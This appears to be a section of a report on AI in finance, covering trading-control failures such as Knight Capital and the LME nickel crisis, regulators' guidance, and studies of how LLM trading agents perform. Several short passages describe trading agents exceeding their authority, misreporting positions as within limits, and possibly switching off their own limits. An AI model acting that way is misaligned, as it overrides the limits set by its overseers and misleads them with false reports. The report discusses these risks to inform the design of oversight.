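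A researcher who studies venture funds that screen start-ups with AI warned in an interview with HEC Paris that the screening could distort the funding of early breakthroughs. A model trained on past successes may undervalue a company unlike any of them, much as investors undervalue founders who don't fit a stereotype.

A similar division of work seems likely in mergers, share offerings and private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies), although this is inferred from the tasks, not measured. In a merger, a program can compare prices in past deals and search thousands of contracts for awkward clauses, but a senior adviser may be the one who knows that a family would sell its company only to a buyer who keeps the factory open. In a share offering, a program can draft much of the document that describes the company, but the bank must also find out what large investors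 would pay. Those investors have a reason to name a low price unless they expect the bank to remember it at the next offering. In private credit, a program can check a borrower's monthly accounts, but if the borrower misses a payment, the lender has to judge whether the borrower's owners will put in more money.

In each of these examples, the senior person's value depends partly on having dealt with the same people before and expecting to deal with them again. Junior staff do more of the reading and drafting, so automation probably affects their work first. That could eventually weaken the senior roles too, because junior staff build their own contacts while doing this work.

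### Which advantages could a machine acquire?

A program could easily set the discounts that bond dealers give their regular customers, because dealers seem to reward things they can count, such as how much a customer trades and how often the customer buys bonds that others have just sold. The dealer's managers would still decide how much money to risk in a crisis.

In one respect, a program could keep orders more confidential than a broker can, because it could compare sealed orders from buyers and sellers and reveal nothing unless two matched. Clients would have to trust the firm running the program not to trade on the information, though outside audits could help. The harder problem is that many investors have no order to submit until somebody suggests one. To suggest trades, a program would need data on what investors own and what would persuade them to sell, which large investors have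 good reasons not to share.

Soft information in lending may be easier to capture. Loan officers at the Chinese company already write down their reasons, so a program could learn from thousands of comments which reasons predicted repayment. But borrowers would adapt. If mentioning family support made approval more likely, many more applicants would mention it, and someone would have to check whether it was true. A supplier that sees its customer's orders every month has less of this problem because orders are harder to fake.

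Access to private deals and executives depends on the other side's consent, so better forecasts aren't enough to get it. A founder can turn down any investor, and a chief executive can decline to meet an AI agent. If executives did agree, an agent that had read every earlier call might ask sharper questions than most fund managers. But a company that answered every investor's agent would in effect be publishing its answers, so the meetings would no longer give any investor, human or AI, an advantage.

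## What can people do when machines trade too fast to follow?

Regulators have investigated several failures to supervise trading programs, often reconstructing events to the minute or the second. Because an error that a supervisor catches in time rarely gets an official report, these accounts can't be used to estimate how often supervision works. They are good evidence, though, of what people manage to do once a program is out of control.

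### The flash crash, May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling that afternoon when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Gains on the futures would offset losses on its shares if the market kept falling. According to the official account by the two US market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company started a program at 2:32 p.m. that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

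Under a rule like this, selling can lead to more selling. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume doubles, the program tries to sell 18,000, even though no new buyers have arrived.

In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. CME's computer then stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do this whenever a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a certain level, would push the price too far. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until a short auction set a new price.

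Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. CME Group (2010) said the pause had allowed traders to supply the missing orders. The timing fits that explanation. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began before the sale ended. But few people could have understood the situation and typed an order in five seconds. Programs probably entered most of the new orders, and the main human contribution came earlier, when the exchange's staff decided what would trigger the pause.

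The pause covered the futures but not the shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading shares after a sharp price move so that staff could decide whether to continue, according to the official summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). This protected each firm but took buyers out of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. After the market closed, exchanges agreed to cancel those trades.

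### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of US share trading. In July 2012, it updated its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, for a new service starting on August 1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new service reused the signal that had once switched that code on. The old code originally stopped trading when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares without testing whether the old code still worked.

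When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 small orders and kept trading on them without stopping. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

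Knight's staff had several chances to catch the problem. Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Senior staff noticed large positions building at the open. Their monitoring screen displayed the positions but not the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

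Knight's technology staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers also began running the old code. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have limited the loss.

### Nickel trading in London, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) crisis started with traders who had bet on falling nickel prices, not with a faulty program. As prices rose, these traders rushed to buy contracts back, which pushed prices up further. The exchange could not see many of their positions because they had made the trades privately. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025) to the exchange describes how the people on duty responded.

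The exchange's price bands automatically rejected orders too far from recent prices. On March 7, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a ton to $50,300. Staff widened the bands several times and sometimes switched them off. That evening, senior managers knew that another rise could leave several member firms unable to meet their margin calls, the payments a clearing house demands when positions lose money. They went home without telling the night staff in Hong Kong to call them if the price rose again.

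| London time, March 8 | Price per ton | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | About $50,000 | Trading reopened, and night staff began widening the bands |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Night staff switched the bands off |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | A board member had woken at about 5:30 and seen the price on his phone |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Senior managers had just begun to discuss it |
| 7:30 a.m. | Below the peak | Managers met and decided to suspend trading |
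| 8:15 a.m. | None | Trading stopped |

The night staff thought their most important job was to let genuine trades through. They had been trained to spot typing errors and faulty algorithms, and they judged that neither had caused these orders. *LME fined for failing to hit the brakes in nickel crisis* reports that one of them said the team had decided to "let the market decide" where the price should go. Only senior managers had the authority to suspend the market, and those dealing with the crisis did not learn until about March 9 that the bands had been off.

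The exchange then canceled every nickel trade made since midnight. Margin calls based on a price of about $80,000 would have totaled about $20 billion and probably made several members default. But the cancellation shifted losses to other traders. A trader who had bought nickel at $45,000 on March 7 and sold it at $80,000 the next morning lost the sale but was still bound by the purchase. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued, and the High Court ruled that the cancellation was lawful, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*.

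### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2, 2022

Eight weeks later, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share index units instead of the field for the dollar value. At about $7,700 a unit, the order came to $444 billion.

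The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the software had used −1 as the unit price. The screen showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning the software allowed a person to override. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that gave the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

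The bank's automatic controls removed most of the order.

| Stage | Amount removed | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | | $444 billion |
| Blocks that the trader could not override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

The program that handled the sale also helped, because it was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, while an index of European shares fell just over 4% from the previous day's close. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when another screen showed a large short position instead of the expected long one, and canceled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The bank lost $48 million.

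The people responsible for catching such errors missed it. The usual monitoring desk was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed over to another team eight minutes before the order. That team received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. It was busy calling other desks to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and that team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

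### Which human actions were fast enough?

People did four kinds of work in these cases. They set limits beforehand, stopped trading, repaired the damage and answered for it afterwards.

| Work | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Citigroup's blocks on single orders | Acted before the first sale |
| Setting limits | CME's trading pause | Acted as soon as the trigger occurred |
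| Stopping by hand | Citigroup's trader | 14 minutes |
| Stopping by hand | Knight's staff | 45 minutes |
| Stopping by hand | LME's managers | Almost 3.5 hours after staff switched off the bands |
| Repairing | Exchanges canceled trades in 2010 and 2022 | Same day |
| Answering | Regulators fined Knight, Citigroup and the LME | 14 months to three years |

Only the limits worked at machine speed, and only when a program enforced them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the router within about a second of the error starting.

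Setting a limit well still takes judgment. Citigroup suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived, and in March 2020 staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. In May 2022 the 15% trigger suspended eight of the orders, and the FCA found that a 5% trigger would have suspended more.

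Repair can be slower because the damage is no longer growing. It also raises questions that a program can't settle by calculation, such as whether a trader should keep an honest profit made from someone else's error. After the flash crash, CME Group asked for uniform standards for canceling trades, set in advance. These would make decisions more predictable, but no standard written before 2022 could have anticipated every argument over that year's canceled nickel trades.

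In all three cases that ended in fines, regulators punished the firms for poor controls rather than for the original mistake, so none could escape by blaming software or a junior employee. Knight paid the SEC (2013) $12 million, far less than its trading loss. Citigroup paid the FCA £27.8 million and the Bank of England's supervisory arm another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), together more than it lost on the trades. The LME paid £9.2 million, although the FCA accepted that large private positions were the biggest cause of the price swings.

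A fine years later can't stop a trading program, but the prospect of being fined gives managers a reason to pay for better limits. Citigroup's record suggests that this incentive is weak until something goes wrong. Its New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Its London desk didn't get the same block until 11 days after the error.

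### What the rules require

US Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokerage firms with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls must be designed to prevent mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year.

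An executive's signature does little to prevent errors if the executive doesn't know what to ask about the controls. Knight was already subject to the rule in 2012, but it checked orders before they entered its router and not after they left, so it couldn't see that 212 orders had become millions. Its chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it didn't state that the controls met the rule's requirements.

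Exchanges have their own controls, which apply to all traders at once. Under EU law, an exchange that runs an electronic order book must be able to halt or limit trading automatically when the price moves sharply. In the United States, each share now has a price band around its recent average, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The LME has added a daily limit of 15% above or below the last closing price, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). Starting from $50,300, this limit would have capped nickel at about $57,800 on the morning of March 8.

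The argument against such limits is that if a mine collapses and nickel is suddenly worth twice as much, a limit only delays the price change and traps traders who need to get out. Before the crisis, the LME held that trading should stay free unless the market became disorderly. A limit would not have removed the private bets that drove the price up in 2022, but it would have given managers in London time to wake up and think.

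European rules also require each trading firm to have a kill function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once, and to set maximum order sizes and price limits in its own systems. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Each year it must assess its systems and controls, and senior managers must approve the report. In the UK, people who approve or monitor trading algorithms also need a yearly certificate from their employer that they are fit for the job, which makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody was in charge.

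A kill function could have saved Knight most of its loss if somebody had been willing to use it in the first minute. But a person has to decide to use it while unsure what is wrong, knowing that a false alarm will anger customers. It also can't undo trades already made. And if many firms use theirs in the same minute, the market loses its buyers, much as happened in 2010 when firms' stock-trading systems stopped automatically.

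### What regulators and asset managers say about AI agents

An AI agent that trades is a program, so these rules already apply to it. Regulators have mostly said so in guidance and speeches, without writing new rules. In December 2025, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, added its first section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA (2025)). In it, FINRA asks firms to consider how they will monitor which systems an agent can reach, track its actions and decisions, restrict what it can do, and decide when a person must step in.

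The following month, FINRA described trade execution agents, which analyze the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight (FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). It warned that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. Agents also lack human judgment and tacit knowledge (what people know but can't write down), according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA asked firms for their experiences instead of proposing a rule. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, limits on scope, strong supervision and good records were becoming the minimum that firms should expect.

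*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer's reading of the guidance, goes further and argues that a firm's duties to supervise its business, test its supervision and keep records apply with more force once a system can act and not just write. If that is right, a firm whose agent places a bad order is in much the same position as Knight was and will need to show that its controls were reasonable.

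Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank has been exploring kill switches for trading to contain a market collapse caused by AI. In Europe, the law already requires a switch for one firm's agents. A switch for many firms would need someone with the authority to use it and a way to decide whether a fall in prices is a collapse or is justified. LME managers struggled with the same decision for a whole day.

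Supervisors are also considering AI for their own work. In October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said AI agents could help its staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgments (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026)).

Asset managers describe a similar split. Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of Acadian, says the firm combines AI-driven trade execution with human oversight (Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*). Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, but FINRA also takes the risk of rogue agents seriously. Speakers at a Bloomberg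 event in autumn 2026 also stressed keeping a human in the loop, which led Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, to ask how long that would last.

### When the system explains itself

An ordinary trading algorithm follows rules that its developers can read. Investigators could explain Knight's loss by examining the code on the eighth server, and sending the same orders to that server would have caused the same error again. An agent built on a language model plans in words, based on its instructions and whatever it has read, and may plan differently the next time. Its developers can't trace a trade to a particular line of code.

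However, the agent can describe what it did and why, and a supervisor will be tempted to rely on the description. Suppose a manager tells an agent to buy no more than 50,000 shares. The agent sends an order for 50,000, gets no confirmation because of a slow connection, and sends another. Both orders go through, so it ends the day with 100,000 shares, but it reports, "Bought 50,000 shares, within the limit." The report is wrong, even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone, and a manager who reads only the report will approve it.

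The research agents that Haque and colleagues tested already made errors of this kind, as did the chatbots that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk studied, so a report that looks sensible can rest on a false figure.

People have trusted a system's reports on its own work before. Citigroup's trader looked at the one field on the screen that was wrong, while other fields displayed the correct value. A record kept outside the system protects a firm in both cases. A separate program could compare the agent's orders with the trades that the exchange confirms and with the limit the manager set. Knight had no such check, although comparing the orders entering its router with those leaving it would not have required AI.

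Limits also have to be outside the agent's control. Telling a model what not to do is a weak safeguard, as GPT-6 Astra's use of sources from after the cutoff date showed. In the nickel case, the night staff had permission to switch off the bands, and did so because the bands were getting in the way of what they thought was their job. An agent told to complete a purchase and allowed to change its own limits could do the same for the same reason.

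Knight's staff had no quick way to find out which system was creating the positions on their screen, but a manager can ask an agent about its positions and read its written plan before it trades. This is useful when a trade takes hours to arrange and when the manager checks the agent's answers against independent records.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

A firm that promises a "human in the loop" could mean at least three arrangements, which do not give the same protection. A person may approve each trade before it happens, watch while the system trades and step in if necessary, or set the limits and review the results afterwards.

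Having a person approve each trade works if the trades are few and can wait. A pension fund whose agent proposes one large bond purchase a day can have someone spend half an hour on it. Approval fails when the program's advantage is speed, because a trader needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, and Knight's router made more than 350 trades in that time. People can also approve an order without reading it, as shown by the Citigroup trader who personally confirmed a sale of $196 billion.

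Human monitoring can fail even when events unfold over minutes. The Citigroup trader, who knew the trade best, took three and a half minutes to cancel the order after noticing the problem. Alerts can help people notice sooner, but only if there are few enough to read. At two seconds a line, the trader would have needed almost 24 minutes to read all 711 warnings, longer than the whole incident lasted.

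Fewer alerts would help, but somebody has to decide which ones to drop. Suppose a desk receives 200 alerts a day and one in 10,000 is serious. A serious alert then appears about every 50 working days, and a person who dismisses every alert will be right 99.99% of the time, so that person learns to dismiss them. If the desk raises its thresholds to receive only ten alerts a day, people will read them, but the serious one may be filtered out, as happened when Citigroup's software showed only eight.

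Warnings also work better when they are hard to ignore. One message reading "This order is 7,600 times larger than the amount you usually trade" would probably have worked better than 711 separate lines, and a block that the trader could not override would have worked even if the trader had not read it.

Of the things human intervention depends on, skill is the slowest to fail and the hardest to measure. The LME introduced its nickel price bands in 2018, but the outer band did not restrict any trading until March 7, 2022, so the night staff handled their first real case during one of the worst crises in the exchange's history. They had never been trained to recognize a disorderly market made up of genuine trades, which suggests missing training more than fading skill. But the better automatic controls work, the fewer real emergencies people see, and a firm that has stopped hiring junior traders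 will eventually have supervisors who have never traded by hand.

Regular drills are a partial remedy. A firm could send false orders through a copy of its systems at an unannounced time, record how long staff take to stop them, and check whether the person on duty knows who has the authority to halt trading. Such a drill could have shown both Knight and the LME that their staff had no emergency procedure. The firm could also use the response time to estimate how much its program might lose before anyone stops it, and set the automatic limit below that.

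## How well do AI agents trade on their own?

An AI agent that trades on its own reads market data, decides what to buy or sell, and places the orders without asking its user to approve each one. Thousands of people gave such agents money in 2026, so researchers can now measure what the agents earned.

### How an agent places a trade

In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies and divided a trading agent into four parts, one each for collecting information, storing past experience, reasoning about what to do, and placing orders. In the systems described below, the language model does the reasoning and ordinary software handles most of the other tasks.

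*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses a simple benchmark to test agents on US shares. After every fifth trading day, a program gives the model a prompt describing the market's trend and volatility, the account's cash and holdings, and the recent returns and up to three recent headlines for each of 56 large companies. The model replies with a list of orders, such as buying a stock until it makes up 8% of the account or selling half of a holding. An empty list leaves the holdings unchanged.

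The program then applies fixed rules to the model's choices. It allows at most ten holdings, skips orders for shares that don't exist, carries out the rest at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs. If the model's reply makes no sense, the program leaves the account unchanged.

Other agents act through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like look up prices or place an order. Some agents also run much more often, every few minutes or hours.

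Earlier trading programs left more of the decision to people. An execution algorithm carries out a purchase someone else has chosen. Statistical models like Cao and colleagues' AI analyst predict a number, and people write the rule that turns it into a trade. A language-model agent can follow plain-language instructions, read the news directly and give reasons for its orders.

AI agents are also slower and less consistent than conventional trading algorithms. The agents in these studies made decisions every five minutes to every week, so they weren't competing with programs that update quotes in a fraction of a second. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same market situations three times each and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and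 two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. An ordinary execution algorithm would normally make the same choice every time.

### Two fleets of live agents

Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, which built and ran two trading systems in 2026. Agents in the first system traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies that are based on jokes and have no business behind them. Agents in the second traded perpetual futures, which follow the price of an asset and never expire.

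| | Memecoin agents | Futures agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 26 to March 18 | June 8 to August 15 |
| Accounts | 3,505 | 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | Real, supplied by users | Mostly simulated, $10,000 each, at live prices |
| Assets | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |

Users of both systems set sliders for things like risk and trading frequency, and could also write a strategy in their own words.

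The median memecoin account lost about half its value, and only 16.2% of accounts finished in profit. Fees could explain much of this loss, because every trade carried a 2.3% fee. An account that moved all its money in and out of a coin 15 times would have lost half of it to fees even if prices had never changed. Users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they deposited, which suggests that larger accounts lost much less than the median one.

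The futures agents are a better test of skill because their fees were far lower. Between June 8 and July 26 they lost $217,000 in total, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Barton and colleagues compared them with a sample of individual traders on the exchange whose prices the system used. The first two rows of the table cover four days in August, and the third covers a week.

| Measure | AI agents | Individual traders |
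|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit | 15% | 53% |

The comparison covers a short period. The individual traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost their money and quit. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so the market's direction during that period may explain part of the gap. However, the simulation favored the agents because it did not charge them for market impact or for the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other.

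Other evidence also indicates that the agents could not predict the direction of prices. Barton and colleagues sorted the futures agents by strategy, prompt and starting date, and found no group with a profit distinguishable from luck. The agents tended to buy what had just gone up. They entered trades after a rise of more than 0.75% in an hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by trading at random times, and on average the price then fell slightly over the next four hours. The memecoin agents' trades showed a similar pattern.

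The futures agents also didn't adjust their leverage for risk. They typically used five times leverage, which multiplies gains and losses by five, in both calm and volatile markets. At that leverage, an ordinary hour's price move would change the value of the stake by about 1.5% in the calmest markets and almost 9% in the most volatile. The median return fell from −10.6 basis points in the calmest markets to −98.2 in the most volatile.

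The owners' settings contributed to these losses. Agents that followed recent price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of forced closures, in which the system closes a position because its losses are too large. Similar agents with lower frequency settings had no forced closures in 411 positions.

Some prompts required agents to state how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents that stated this figure suffered forced closures more often, in 5.8% of cases against 1.2% for agents that didn't. Barton and colleagues think the agents stated it when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, but the agents would still not have made money.

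People's choices seem to have mattered in the memecoin fleet too. Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never wrote to their agent, 41% finished in profit. The group is small and its members may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove the sliders caused the better results.

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began in November 2025, in which AI agents traded US shares every hour with $10,000 of simulated money each. The models could explain financial ideas well but often missed important events and struggled to trade profitably.

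### The difference between beta and alpha

An agent's beta measures how much its portfolio's value moves with the market. As with funds, its alpha is its return minus what this market exposure alone would have earned.

A low beta can look like skill when prices fall. Suppose an agent keeps 60% of its money in shares that move with the market and the rest in cash, which earns 3% a year. If the market loses 17%, the agent loses 9% (0.6 × −17% + 0.4 × 3%). It beats the market by 8 points without picking better shares, and its alpha is zero.

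Wang applied this test to six models, and also subtracted what the agents would have earned from favoring small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. The benchmark replays three periods of the US stock market. To keep the agents from using knowledge of the future, it shows each headline only after the minute it was published, and it runs each period once with real names and once with names and dates hidden. The table gives the average returns with names hidden. The trend-following rule buys shares when their recent average price rises above a longer-term average.

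| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend following | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

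Every model beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, but mainly because it held fewer shares. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the fund in 2020, and none did in 2026. The rule's huge gain in 2020 is partly due to hindsight, since the 56 companies are all large today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% that year.

None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero. A single run is weak evidence, because a year of returns is too little to reliably detect an alpha smaller than about 14% a year. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The agents' choices therefore probably added nothing and may have cost money.

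Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. Their timing was also poor. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, when prices had mostly recovered.

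The agents preferred companies with good news, but the news did not help them. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about other companies. Prices had usually moved before the agents could trade the next morning, and in the 2026 data, even a trade made an hour after the headline earned no measurable profit.

The benchmark covers only large US companies, whose news thousands of investors read at once. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with small companies or rarely traded bonds, where prices may take longer to reflect what is known.

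The agents followed instructions reliably. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its account in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the agent held 30 percentage points less in shares on average, and the account's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. Such an agent might be useful to an investor who already has a good strategy, even though it can't supply one.

### The account that gained 34.5%

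In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system traded simulated money through a real broker's platform. It gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

The account took much more risk to do so. At its worst it was 26.8% below its previous peak and needed a gain of almost 37% to recover, while the S&P 500 fund never fell more than 6.3% below its own peak. The account also earned less than the fund for each unit of volatility. Its record covers less than six months, and most of its lead came from a rising market in the spring.

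The language model had no part in the gain. The designers had planned for Claude Haiku 4.5 to read company and economic news and produce scores that would adjust the portfolio. But throughout the recorded period, the account used fixed values that the software substitutes when it has no usable answer from the model. The core of the system was a simple momentum rule, which picked the ten shares that had risen most over the previous one and three months.

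Jia and colleagues then replayed the same months with three versions of the system. One used no model, another used the model's scores to adjust the portfolio, and a third also let the model decide how much cash to hold. All three returned between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the model made little difference. Always keeping 5% in cash worked about as well as letting the model choose the amount.

The replays also show how much a simulation can differ from a broker's record. Over the same dates, the original replay earned 25.8 percentage points more than the paper account, partly because its simulated trades went through when the account's did not.

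### Why most simulated results mislead

Most published results for trading agents come from back-tests, which replay past markets and calculate what the agent would have earned. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies for six problems that can make these results look better than they are. None of the studies fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs or the choice of settings. Only four gave even minimal evidence on the sixth problem, whether their results held in more than one kind of market.

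Timing errors in a back-test can make a losing strategy look profitable. Suppose a company reports good earnings at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. If the back-test matches news to prices by date, the agent can use that news to "buy" at the 4:00 p.m. price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It earned 32 basis points per trade when the data had this error and lost 6.7 when it did not.

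Memory is harder to remove, for the same reasons as in forecasting tests. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna could rank how individual shares had moved in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69. Knowing the real names did not improve its forecasts in Wang's test, but a model might use its memory more in another task. Memory could also have affected JPMorgan's test of eight agents, which classify the state of the economy and shift money between assets accordingly. According to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, the bank reported that all eight beat a standard mix of shares and bonds over roughly two decades, after adjusting for risk. But the models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had probably been trained on text about most of those years.

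A study can also choose its assets with hindsight. FinCon, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues examined, included only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a filter that nobody could have applied at the start of the test. CryptoTrade, another of those systems, justified its choice of coins by their market values in June 2024, although part of its test period was in 2023.

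Trading costs matter because agents tend to trade frequently. When other researchers reproduced TradingAgents, a well-known system, on five companies' shares, its return per unit of volatility was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Finally, researchers often try several versions of an agent and report the best. Xu and colleagues give the example of combining four prompts with three memory settings, which makes 12 versions. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average by chance. If the results of 12 equally good versions varied that much by chance, the best would beat their average by about 7 points. For FinMem, another of the 18 systems, researchers chose the risk setting that had earned the most in the test.

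Xia and colleagues found these problems less often. Of 80 systems that placed trades in a back-test, simulation or live market, 47 reported trading costs, 50 separated earlier data from later data properly, and 48 accounted for companies that had disappeared. But Xia and colleagues counted whether a study reported a practice, while Xu and colleagues required full documentation for every experiment in it. Xu and colleagues also chose their 18 studies by hand, so their results can't show how common these problems are across the field. Even by the looser standard, about two in five systems did not report trading costs.

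These problems make the live results and Wang's benchmark more informative than the more numerous back-tests that report high returns, though the reported profits may still be real.

### Could newer models do better?

The agents in these studies mostly used inexpensive models. Barton and colleagues' fleets ran almost entirely on Qwen models. Wang tested models from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, but not GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in *Investor's Last Exam*. The negative results therefore don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do.

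One experiment suggests that a better model might not improve an agent's trading much, at least in short-term crypto. Barton and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models what they would do in 416 situations that the researchers' agents had faced, and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best possible trade. The average shortfall was between 263 and 264 basis points for all three models, too close to tell them apart, although Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run and Qwen3.7-plus cost $8.25. But the experiment replayed past situations and did not test whether the models would have made money.

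All three models received the same information, which may be why they did equally well. A stronger model can't get much more from a price chart and a few headlines that everyone else has seen. It might gain more from long filings. GPT-6 Astra did well at researching these, although its forecasts were much weaker. A good test would give the strongest models these filings and let them trade live for at least a year. Any advantage could still fade as rival firms adopt the same models, just as the early lead of AI-driven hedge funds faded.

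### What banks and fund managers allow

Large financial firms have given their agents much less freedom than the crypto users did. At UBS, agents send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for example when a client's annuity is about to mature, and they can execute a trade only after an adviser approves it. Morgan Stanley's agents help its advisers with routine tasks, and the bank says they will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins, and each has a human manager who checks its work. Almazora also reported a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 51% of banks were testing agents.

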